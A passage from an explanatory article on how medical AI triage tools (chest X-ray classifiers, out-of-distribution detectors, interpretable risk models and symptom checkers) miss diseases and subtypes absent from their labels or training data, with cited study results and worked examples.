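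However, the tool's mistakes were more severe on average than the radiologists'. Plesner explains that radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the software does not. Even with a sensitivity of 98%, the tool could miss every case of a disease omitted from its labels or training images. If 5 of the 1,231 patients had such a disease and the tool missed them all, its overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

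In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal from abnormal chest X-rays and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and specificity was 94.8%, but the confidence interval for specificity ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, which is too wide to plan a service around. In hospital patients, specificity was about 70%, so the software would flag roughly three in ten normal X-rays as abnormal and move them to the front of the queue.

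The review has no evidence about diseases missing from the training data. It included the Google study but left out its tuberculosis and covid-19 datasets because each covered only one disease. One of the 11 studies, apparently from Vasilev's own group, reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any chest X-ray classifier.

For our patient, a model trained directly on "normal" and "abnormal" would probably flag the pneumonia without needing a label for consolidation. But like any rule that prioritises every abnormal X-ray, it would put too many patients at the front of the queue. A hospital could reasonably use the model as a backup to a list of urgent findings, ranking X-rays with no listed finding but a high abnormality score below those with urgent findings and above the clearly normal ones.

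### Detectors for unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution detector scores how different a case is from the training data, so that the hospital can send unfamiliar cases to a person. Most detectors work on an existing model, and many need no labelled examples of the missing disease.

An X-ray can be unfamiliar to an AI system because of the disease it shows or because of how someone took it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the standard terms for these cases, semantic shift and covariate shift. In semantic shift, a new class appears, such as a disease absent from training. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. A detector can detect one kind of shift very well and still be useless for the other, so a claim that a product "detects unfamiliar images" means little until the supplier says which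 kind it tested.

Three common scores are easy to write down. In each of them, a higher number means a less familiar image:

```
softmax score  = 1 − highest probability given to any label
energy score   = −log( sum of exp(score) over all labels )
distance score = 1 − highest similarity to any label's average
```

The softmax score is one minus the highest softmax probability given to any label. If no label gets a high probability, the score is high and the image may show something new. For our patient, the highest probability was 74%, so the score is 0.26.

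The energy score uses the information that softmax throws away. Here are the two sets of label scores that produced identical percentages:

| Label scores | Highest probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0, 10.5, 10.0 | 74% | 0.26 | −12.3 |
| 2.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 74% | 0.26 | −2.3 |

The softmax score cannot separate these images. The energy score is higher for the one with low label scores, where nothing fitted well.

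The distance score is based on the penultimate layer rather than the labels' probabilities. In that layer, each image is a list of several hundred numbers. The detector averages these lists for each label and measures how closely the direction of a new image's list matches that of each average, with 1 for a perfect match. The score is 1 minus the highest similarity. If an X-ray has a similarity of 0.9 to the "normal" average and 0.4 to the "effusion" average, its score is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, which means the image is less like the training images. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) describes two variants. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how widely each label's images are spread around their average, and nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to individual training images.

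Shi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that most detection methods assume each image has exactly one label, but a chest X-ray can have several. The softmax score in particular makes little sense for a product that gives each finding an independent probability.

### Choosing the threshold

A detector needs a threshold above which the hospital treats a case as unfamiliar. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease that is missing from the training data and the other 980 do not. These counts are invented:

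| Threshold | Other patients referred, of 980 | New disease caught, of 20 | New disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle | 49 | 9 | 11 |
| Low | 196 | 15 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from the top row's value to the bottom row's catches 11 more patients with the new disease, but it also refers 186 more patients who don't have it. Some of those 186 would have rare diseases that are on the label list. Anudeep and Sundaresan note that detectors often confuse rare diseases with new ones, since a disease with few training images also looks unfamiliar.

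A hospital can choose its threshold by the number of extra cases its staff can handle, as NHS Grampian did with its cancer software. But it can't measure how many new diseases a given threshold will miss, because that would require examples of them. Researchers instead withhold some diseases from training and use them as stand-ins for new ones.

Referring an unfamiliar case to a radiologist only helps if the radiologist reads it sooner, since every X-ray on an ordinary worklist reaches a radiologist eventually. If the priority settings have no row for "unfamiliar", the rule described earlier would return "routine", and the detector would not change the patient's wait.

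### How well detectors find new diseases

Recent tests show that detectors recognize images from unfamiliar equipment far more easily than images of unfamiliar diseases. Anudeep and Sundaresan trained a detector called MARVEL on retinal photographs, images of skin lesions and slides of bowel tissue. They left some classes out of each training set, then tested the detector on those classes and on images from a different device or with a different stain.

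| Images | AUC, withheld classes | Withheld-class images passed as familiar | AUC, different device or stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.60 | 91% | above 0.99 |
| Skin | 0.54 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.69 | 84% | 0.97 |

The middle column shows results at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images and needlessly refers the other 5%. At that threshold, the detector caught about 5% of the withheld skin lesions, which is no better than picking 5% of all the images at random.

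MARVEL still beat the five earlier methods in the comparison, though only narrowly on retinas and skin. Several of those methods scored below 0.5 on skin, meaning they tended to rate the new lesions as *more* familiar than the known ones. Anudeep and Sundaresan say the task is difficult because a new disease looks much like the diseases the model already covers, especially the rare ones.

Part of MARVEL's training may also have suited this task poorly. The team used everyday photographs to teach it to recognize unfamiliar images, which is a version of the "other" label. It then separated everyday photographs from medical images almost perfectly, but few radiology departments need a system to do that.

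These results have some weaknesses. The retinal test had only 113 images from withheld classes, and the withheld bowel classes were background, debris and normal tissue rather than diseases. The paper lists melanoma as both a known and a withheld class in the skin test. This looks like a misprint, but if melanoma was in both groups, a score near 0.5 would be expected.

MARVEL's average AUC for retinal images was 0.91 despite its weak result on new diseases, because the paper averages five kinds of unfamiliarity and the other four all scored above 0.95. A hospital that read only the average might think the system handles new diseases well.

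A second 2026 test found much the same. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, used a model for retinal photographs with two known classes, normal and diabetic retinopathy. They then added 300 images of glaucoma and macular degeneration, two serious eye diseases outside the list. The AUCs for detecting these were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.40 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.54 |
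| PROTON | 0.63 |
| Softmax with detailed written descriptions | 0.67 |

PROTON combines the softmax score with a distance score. It needs no training data because it builds its averages while the system is running, from images the model has classified with high confidence. The method that uses written descriptions needs an expert to write them at several levels of detail, with help from ChatGPT. Das and colleagues report a figure of 0.54 for the softmax score on new diseases, which is close to chance, although they comment that the score already separates these diseases well.

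No single formula performed best in both papers. With MARVEL, the softmax score had the highest average AUC and the distance-based scores had the lowest. With the retinal model that Das and colleagues used, distance-based scores did much better than softmax at detecting photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. A hospital would have to test a detector on its own model and patients.

Evidence for chest X-rays is more limited. Das and colleagues tested PROTON on a chest X-ray model whose known classes were "normal" and "pneumonia", and the AUC rose from 0.45 with the softmax score to 0.90 with PROTON. However, the test used unfamiliar images of those classes, not images of new diseases. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a more relevant test, in which a model that screens for types of pneumonia receives chest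 X-rays with other findings.

Test results also depend on which images stand in for the missing disease. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) withholds classes to imitate diseases missing from training, but where a dataset has only two classes, the split is between healthy and diseased images. Telling these apart is easier than telling a new disease from twenty familiar ones, so a good score on such a split would be weak evidence that a method can detect a new disease.

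These detectors flag images unlike the training data, so they are suited to diseases whose images are missing from it. They could easily fail when only the label is missing, and no threshold can fix that. If the training set contained thousands of unlabelled pneumonia X-rays, our pneumonia patient's X-ray may resemble them too closely to be flagged. An unusual subtype of a listed disease may be missed for a similar reason.

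### Asking a newer model for a disease by name

Newer vision-language models have reduced this problem for diseases that someone thinks to ask about. They learn from images paired with text, so they can compare an X-ray with a written phrase. A hospital could in principle add "consolidation" to the label list by typing it, without collecting labelled images.

The CXR-LT 2026 competition tested AI systems on six findings left off the training label list: enlarged lymph nodes, air pockets in the lung, goitre, infarction (tissue death from a blocked blood supply), thinning bones and curvature of the spine. Teams could use the names of these findings, but not labelled example images of them. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best team had an average AUC of 0.93 on the 30 listed findings and 0.81 on the six unlisted ones. The second team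 scored 0.92 and 0.67. On the unlisted findings, the third team scored 0.59 and the other four scored close to 0.5, which is chance level.

An AUC of 0.81 is well above the 0.54 to 0.69 of the detectors in the retinal, skin and bowel tests, but the tasks were different. The competition models received the names of the six findings and had to match them to X-rays. Every X-ray in that part of the test had at least one of the six, so the competition didn't measure how often a model would mistake a patient with one of these findings for a healthy one. Curvature of the spine accounted for 245 of the 305 X-rays in the larger of the two test sets.

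The best team's models had learned from a large collection of chest X-rays and their reports. Those reports may well have mentioned scoliosis or goitre, in which case the models had encountered these findings in training even though they were missing from the label list. Training on reports helps a hospital that wants to add pneumonia to the list, because reports mention pneumonia very often. It would help less with a disease that no radiologist had yet described.

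Turning the scores into flags was harder than ranking the X-rays. The organisers applied a threshold of 0.5 to every model and calculated the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On the six unlisted findings, the winning team scored 0.12, while three teams whose rankings were barely better than chance scored 0.23. The 0.5 threshold was evidently wrong for the winning model on these findings. Choosing a better one requires labelled examples, which a hospital may not have for a disease it has just added.

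## Subtypes and treatments that the labels do not record

A label list can include a disease but not its most dangerous form. The label "pneumonia", for example, covers both a lobe of the lung that has turned white on the X-ray and faint patches that a doctor could easily overlook. Training a model on that single label gives it no information about which form each patient has.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a model performs poorly on an unlabelled subtype but a good average for the whole label conceals the failure.

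Unrecorded treatment causes a similar problem. Treated patients may look different on an X-ray or survive more often, and a model can learn these effects of treatment instead of the signs or dangers of the disease.

### How a large subtype hides a small one

The sensitivity for a label is a weighted average of the sensitivities for its subtypes:

```
overall sensitivity = sum of (subtype's share of patients × subtype's sensitivity)
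```

In the invented example from the first section, the software flagged 45 of 50 pneumonia patients. Suppose that 40 of them had dense consolidation and 10 had a faint, patchy form:

| Subtype | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Faint | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All pneumonia | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The average is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 90%. A rival product that flagged 36 of the dense cases and 9 of the faint ones would also score 90%. A hospital that saw only the overall figure could not tell the products apart, even though the first missed four times as many faint cases as the rival.

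Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern in a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994, which is nearly perfect. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance, so the groups below overlap:

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
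| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, though cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The counts are approximate because the published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of patients. Removing the subtle fractures from the test would raise overall sensitivity only from 98.1% to about 98.6%. Doctors can usually see a badly displaced fracture without help, so they would most need the model for subtle fractures, where it was weakest.

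Breast imaging has a similar problem. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models were more likely to miss an abnormality if it involved architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This remained true after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

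Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays. The dataset's 14 labels include pneumothorax but not chest drains.

A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test cases as having a drain or not:

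| Pneumothorax | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In patients without a drain, four in ten flags were false alarms.

A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. A drain means that a doctor has already found the problem, so moving that X-ray up the worklist helps little. In this test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measures detection in patients who no longer needed triage.

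The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the team had compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. The comparison groups probably differed, so the size of the gap between the two groups' AUCs is uncertain.

Pneumothoraces without drains might also be harder to detect because they are smaller, but *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* provides evidence that size is not the full explanation. The paper tests a closely related model, CheXNet, on pneumothoraces grouped by size. CheXNet performed poorly at every size when patients had no drains, and it did notably better as the share of patients with drains rose.

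Checking a model by age or sex can reveal a gap like this without revealing its cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a statistically significant difference in pneumothorax performance between men and women in ordinary data, but not after balancing the data for chest drains.

Newer models seem to have the same weakness, perhaps to a lesser degree. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared several vision-language models, and all but one detected pneumothorax better on X-rays with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. However, they used software to label drains in patients without pneumothorax, and it missed drains in some of the images they inspected.

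### Three ways to find hidden subtypes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods: schema completion, error auditing and clustering. A hospital or developer can apply any of them to the test data alone, without relabelling a large training set.

In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subtypes matter and label them in the test data. This is how the radiologist found the weakness on subtle and cervical hip fractures. A professional body could publish a standard list of subtypes for every supplier to report results for. But the list can include only subtypes that experts have thought of, and labelling them all may take too long. A new disease or treatment can also make the list out of date.

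Labelling even one extra feature can be difficult. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert still don't include drain labels, so researchers train software to add them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy. Its test images came from a collection that, according to Pedersen and colleagues, contains only patients with pneumothorax, so the result doesn't show how well the detector finds drains in other patients. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers built a weaker detector, with an AUC of 0.84, and discarded the X-rays where its predictions were uncertain.

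Schema completion can also reveal performance differences that matter little to patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a set of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease as abnormal, which probably contributed to the lower score. The team considers this gap unlikely to matter clinically because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

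In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. The auditor doesn't need a list of subtypes and can concentrate on the ones the model gets wrong. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is hard when a subtype is rare. If only two of 1,000 X-rays show the subtype, the auditor may see a single mistake and take it for an ordinary miss.

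The 2019 team used k-means clustering to sort images into groups, based on each image's numbers from a late layer of the model. K-means puts each image in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The team tried two to five groups and compared a group with many errors to one with few.

For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist would have a good chance of spotting the difference. The method didn't work on the bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Clustering can find a subtype only if the model's internal numbers separate it from the rest, and a person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

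*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer clustering method with a model that detects enlarged hearts. The method sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups, and the model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across them. Its sensitivity ranged only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and race.

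Part of that contrast comes from the method, which uses the model's own predictions to help form the groups. If a group contains mostly X-rays that the model called positive, its sensitivity will be high and its specificity low almost by definition. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining X-rays.

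The results for some groups had no clear explanation. In two groups where many patients had support devices such as tubes, sensitivity was 39% and 15%, and the available records didn't show why it differed. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could still send patients in groups where the model performs poorly to a specialist while experts look for the cause.

### How asthma came to look protective

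A treatment can also mislead a model by changing the patient's outcome, even if it leaves no visible trace. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example involving pneumonia.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death.

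In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die at a lower rate than average, because hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Caruana and colleagues list 46 pieces of information about each patient, including medical history, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings, but none about the care the patient received in hospital. The models therefore learned to predict the risk of death after treatment, while triage decisions depend on the risk if the patient goes home.

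About 11% of the 14,199 patients in one of the datasets died. Suppose, hypothetically, that pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma if they were treated at home but only 5% if they were treated in intensive care. If nearly all the patients with asthma went to intensive care, the data would show a death rate of about 5% for them. A model would then rank them as safer than average and recommend home treatment, which would raise their risk of death to 20%.

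An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive treatment, so predicting a low risk for them would improve the model's score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They assumed the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to correct that pattern, but they couldn't see what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned.

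Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate interpretable model. It gives each piece of information its own score, adds scores for a few pairs, and converts the total into a probability:

```
risk score = baseline + score(age) + score(asthma) + ... + score(age and cancer)
probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−risk score))
```

A doctor can view each score as a graph. The graph for asthma showed a negative score, so asthma lowered the predicted risk. If the other scores total −2.2, the predicted probability of death is 10%. An asthma score of −0.5, a value invented for illustration, would lower it to 6%. An expert can set the asthma score to zero, which restores the 10%, or change it to +0.5, which raises the probability to 15%.

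The interpretable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846) on the same data. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rule about it.

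Someone still has to recognise the mistakes in an interpretable model. Most doctors would be suspicious of a graph in which asthma appears to protect people from dying of pneumonia, but they could miss a less surprising error. Correcting the score also requires medical judgement, because the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. The method suits a table of 46 items much better than an X-ray, because a single pixel has no medical meaning for a doctor to check.

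### Training for the worst subtype

For images, researchers have tried changing how the model learns. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, propose a method called GEORGE, which estimates the subtypes and then trains a model to do better on the worst one. It needs no subtype labels:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on the existing labels.
2. Software clusters the images within each label, using the numbers from the model's penultimate layer. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and searches for small ones that standard clustering often misses.
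3. The developer treats each cluster as a subtype and trains a second model to minimise the average error of whichever cluster has the highest.
4. During this training, the developer saves the version that performs best on its worst cluster in a separate set of images.

The third step changes which model counts as better. In this invented example, "loss" is the error that training tries to reduce:

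| | Dense pneumonia (80%) | Faint pneumonia (20%) | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model A because its average loss is lower, while GEORGE selects model B, which is slightly worse on average but much better on faint pneumonia.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four tasks. The figures are accuracies, except for skin lesions, where they are AUCs:

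| Task | Worst subtype, ordinary training | Worst subtype, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits, with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Blond or not blond | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Benign or malignant skin lesions | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

GEORGE helped with the three non-medical tasks. On skin lesions, it made no real difference to the worst-performing subtype, lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, and it lowered the overall AUC. Training with the true subtype labels gave an AUC of 0.875, so more accurate clusters wouldn't have helped either.

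Sohoni and colleagues distinguish between subtypes that a model handles badly because they are rare and subtypes that it handles badly because they are inherently hard to tell from another class. GEORGE can help with rare subtypes, but it can't add information that the image lacks. Faint pneumonia could be difficult for either reason.

The clustering was still useful for skin lesions. Almost half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the software also separated out a group of mostly lesions that had needed a biopsy. A hospital that knew about these groups would realise that the overall AUC of 0.957 overstated performance on its difficult cases.

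Inaccurate clusters can limit the benefit. In the hair colour task, blond men were the hard subtype but made up only 14% of the cluster that best matched them. Training with the true subtype labels gave 89.3% accuracy for blond men, compared with GEORGE's 53.7%. When the team clustered the images using a different pretrained model, accuracy reached 87.3%, but that version did worse than standard GEORGE on the other three tasks.

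Bissoto and colleagues tried the same kind of worst-group training on chest X-rays. One of their poorly performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers, so they trained a new model to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

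GEORGE wouldn't correct the asthma error, because it learns from the recorded outcomes, and treatment had already changed those.

### When the subgroup records are missing

GEORGE's clusters have no names, so someone has to work out what each one contains. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, a method that starts with named characteristics, such as age, sex and image quality. CAPRA is designed for hospitals that don't have these records when they use the software.

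CAPRA first predicts the characteristics from the image. It then calibrates the predictions using a small set of images with real records, so that predictions given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. It gives the most weight to characteristics that it can predict reliably and that are strongly linked to the model's errors. Developers can use the resulting groups to find the model's weaknesses or as input to another training method.

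Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five training methods on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Accuracy for the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy improved in 11. On retinal photographs, real records for 2–5% of the images provided most of the benefit from calibration.

The exception was detecting pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Adding CAPRA to the best existing method lowered its score on the worst group from 77.7% to 74.5% and its balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the existing method had already captured most of the differences between groups. They also acknowledge that they need to test CAPRA at more hospitals.

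For chest X-rays, the characteristics were the patient's age and sex and the angle of the image. They didn't include chest drains or subtypes of disease. A developer could add "chest drain" to the list, but only after someone suspected that drains mattered and labeled a set of examples. CAPRA can fill in missing records for a known characteristic, but it isn't designed to discover a subtype that nobody has thought of.

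## Missing conditions in symptom checkers, emergency scores and chatbots

Triage tools that work from a patient's symptoms can also omit diseases. A symptom checker, for example, can suggest only the diseases in its knowledge base. Some emergency scores have no disease list, and chatbots can name almost any disease that people have written about, but both can still give a seriously ill patient too low a priority.

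### How a symptom checker ranks diseases

*Symptom checkers* (2026) describes the usual output as a list of diagnoses with their probabilities, plus advice on what to do. Bayes' rule is a standard way to calculate such probabilities. It combines how common each disease is with how often the disease causes the patient's symptoms:

```
weight of a disease = share of users who have it
                      × chance of these symptoms in someone who has it
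probability of a disease = its weight / sum of the weights of all listed diseases
```

Suppose our patient enters a fever, a cough and breathlessness into a symptom checker that knows three diseases. These figures are invented:

| Disease | Share of users | Chance of these symptoms | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 10% | 30% | 0.030 | 50% |
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 0.010 | 17% |
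| Pneumonia | 2.5% | 80% | 0.020 | 33% |

The weights add up to 0.060, so pneumonia gets 0.020 / 0.060, or 33%. That is high enough to justify seeing a doctor the same day.

If the developer had left out pneumonia, the weights would add up to 0.040, giving viral infection 75% and asthma 25%. The percentages would still total 100%, as they do in an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, so the patient would see no sign that a condition was missing. The answer would also look more certain, because the top probability would rise from 50% to 75%.

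The only sign of the omission is the smaller sum, which the division removes. A developer could make the software display a warning when the sum is very low, since that means no listed disease explains the symptoms well. The warning probably wouldn't help in this example, because a sum of 0.040 looks normal to anyone who doesn't know it should be 0.060, and unusual symptoms of a listed disease would also produce a low sum.

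Whether the omission leads to undertriage depends on how the tool chooses its advice. If it bases the advice on the most likely disease, it may tell our patient to stay at home with a supposed virus. Alamoudi and colleagues include "red-flag pathways" among the usual parts of AI triage. These rules respond directly to a dangerous symptom, so a rule that sends anyone with severe breathlessness to hospital would work even if pneumonia were missing from the tool. It would not help a patient whose pneumonia had not yet caused a red-flag symptom.

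### How many conditions symptom checkers cover

In 2020, Gilbert and colleagues compared eight popular symptom checkers with seven GPs on 200 vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, a pilot of the Ada symptom checker by the same group, reports that in that comparison some apps excluded up to half of potential users for being too young, too old or pregnant, while Ada suggested a condition for 99.0%.

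This kind of coverage is the share of users who get *any* suggestion, so it is a poor measure of whether diseases are missing. The symptom checker without pneumonia would still give our patient two suggestions, and the case would count as covered.

Later studies mostly recorded cases that an app refused to assess. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) tested 22 apps on 45 vignettes and obtained 796 of a possible 990 triage results, or 80%. Many results were missing because an app accepted only adults or only children. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* explains why one app, K Health, failed on some of a set of 400 vignettes. The app could not start a session for 18 of them because its search engine did not contain the patient's main complaint, and it rejected another 35 because of an age limit.

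*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* used the records of 100 patients with heart attacks to test eight products, two of which could not give heart attack as a diagnosis. This gap is more dangerous than a refusal, which at least tells patients to look for help elsewhere. The researchers had excluded three other products for offering only a limited number of diagnoses, so the proportion among all products may be higher. They collected the data in 2021, and the apps may have changed since.

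A symptom checker can miss a disease that is in its knowledge base because the patient cannot enter the symptom that points to it. Participants in *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* complained that the app had no category for their problem. *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* describes the same problem in software meant for doctors. When a symptom was missing from the menu, some GPs typed it into a "Notes" box, which the software ignored when searching for a diagnosis. One GP would have put "weight loss over weeks" there, a symptom that can point to cancer.

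Developers sometimes remove poorly covered diseases from the test as well. *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support* (2024) describes a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, for diseases that match a patient's notes. The main results include only diagnoses with at least 100 PubMed abstracts, so they don't show how well the tool handles the others. Even conditions that aren't exotic can be poorly covered, and the paper mentions a fractured breastbone as one that may get little attention from researchers.

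### A respiratory model trained on seven diagnosis codes

An Icelandic study shows how a reasonable choice of training data can leave out most of the diseases that cause a symptom. In *Triaging Patients With Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Symptoms in Primary Care*, Ellertsson, Hlynsson and colleagues (2023) trained a model to sort patients with respiratory symptoms before they saw a doctor. The model uses only information that patients could provide themselves through a website.

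The team selected records from Reykjavík-area clinics in which a doctor had diagnosed one of seven conditions, identified by their codes in the International Classification of Diseases. The conditions were the common cold, two categories of influenza, bacterial pneumonia, acute bronchitis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and asthma. After further filtering, 1,500 notes remained for training. Nearly half of these patients were diagnosed with bronchitis, six (0.4%) with bacterial pneumonia, and none with influenza.

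The model scores each patient from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a lower respiratory tract infection, which the team defined as any of the diagnoses except the common cold. It then divides patients into ten risk groups. No patient in groups 1 to 5 showed signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and Ellertsson and colleagues suggest that clinics could stop sending these patients for X-rays.

However, the team chose patients by their eventual diagnosis, while the website would have to sort people who don't have one yet. Someone whose breathlessness comes from a blood clot in the lung, heart failure or a collapsed lung could fill in the same form. Neither the training data nor the test data included patients with those diagnoses, so the published results cannot show what score such a patient would get. The team also left out some pneumonias, because it did not select the classification's separate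 code for pneumonia with no identified organism. The paper's discussion of limitations doesn't mention the excluded diagnoses.

The finding about pneumonia also rests on few patients. The two test sets contained five X-rays with signs of pneumonia, all in the high-risk groups. Even a model that detects only 55% of such patients would catch all five about one time in 20. Cross-validation on the training notes adds roughly a dozen more, again with none in the low-risk groups. But doctors ordered X-rays for only six of the 165 low-risk patients in the first test set, so a mild pneumonia among the other 159 could have gone unnoticed.

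Ellertsson and colleagues did test one diagnosis that was missing from the training notes. Their second test set consisted of 664 notes from patients with influenza:

| | First test set, low risk | First test set, high risk | Influenza, low risk | Influenza, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 165 | 335 | 301 | 363 |
| Average C-reactive protein | 7.9 | 23.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 40% | 56% | 11% | 19% |
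| Seen again in primary care within 7 days | 5.4% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was much higher in the high-risk patients in the first test set. These patients were also about twice as likely to need another appointment, although that difference could be due to chance. In the influenza patients, both differences disappeared, and only antibiotic prescriptions still differed significantly between the groups.

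Ellertsson and colleagues describe the two patterns as similar, but the table suggests that the model was much worse at separating patients with a disease it had not learned. Under the team's definition, every influenza patient had a lower respiratory tract infection, yet the model placed 45% of them in the low-risk groups. This may have done little harm, because most people recover from influenza without treatment, but the same error with a blood clot could be fatal.

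Alamoudi and colleagues cite the Icelandic model in a discussion of real-world deployments, but the study of that model used only past records. They also cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, none of which tested it on real patient data in routine general practice.

### Emergency scores that predict an outcome

Many emergency scores predict what will happen to a patient instead of naming a disease. A developer takes past emergency visits, marks each patient 1 if they went to intensive care and 0 if they did not, and trains a model to predict the mark from age, vital signs and symptoms. The model doesn't need a label for pneumonia. If past patients with low oxygen and rapid breathing often went to intensive care, a pneumonia patient with those signs will get a high score, and so might someone with a disease that nobody has described yet.

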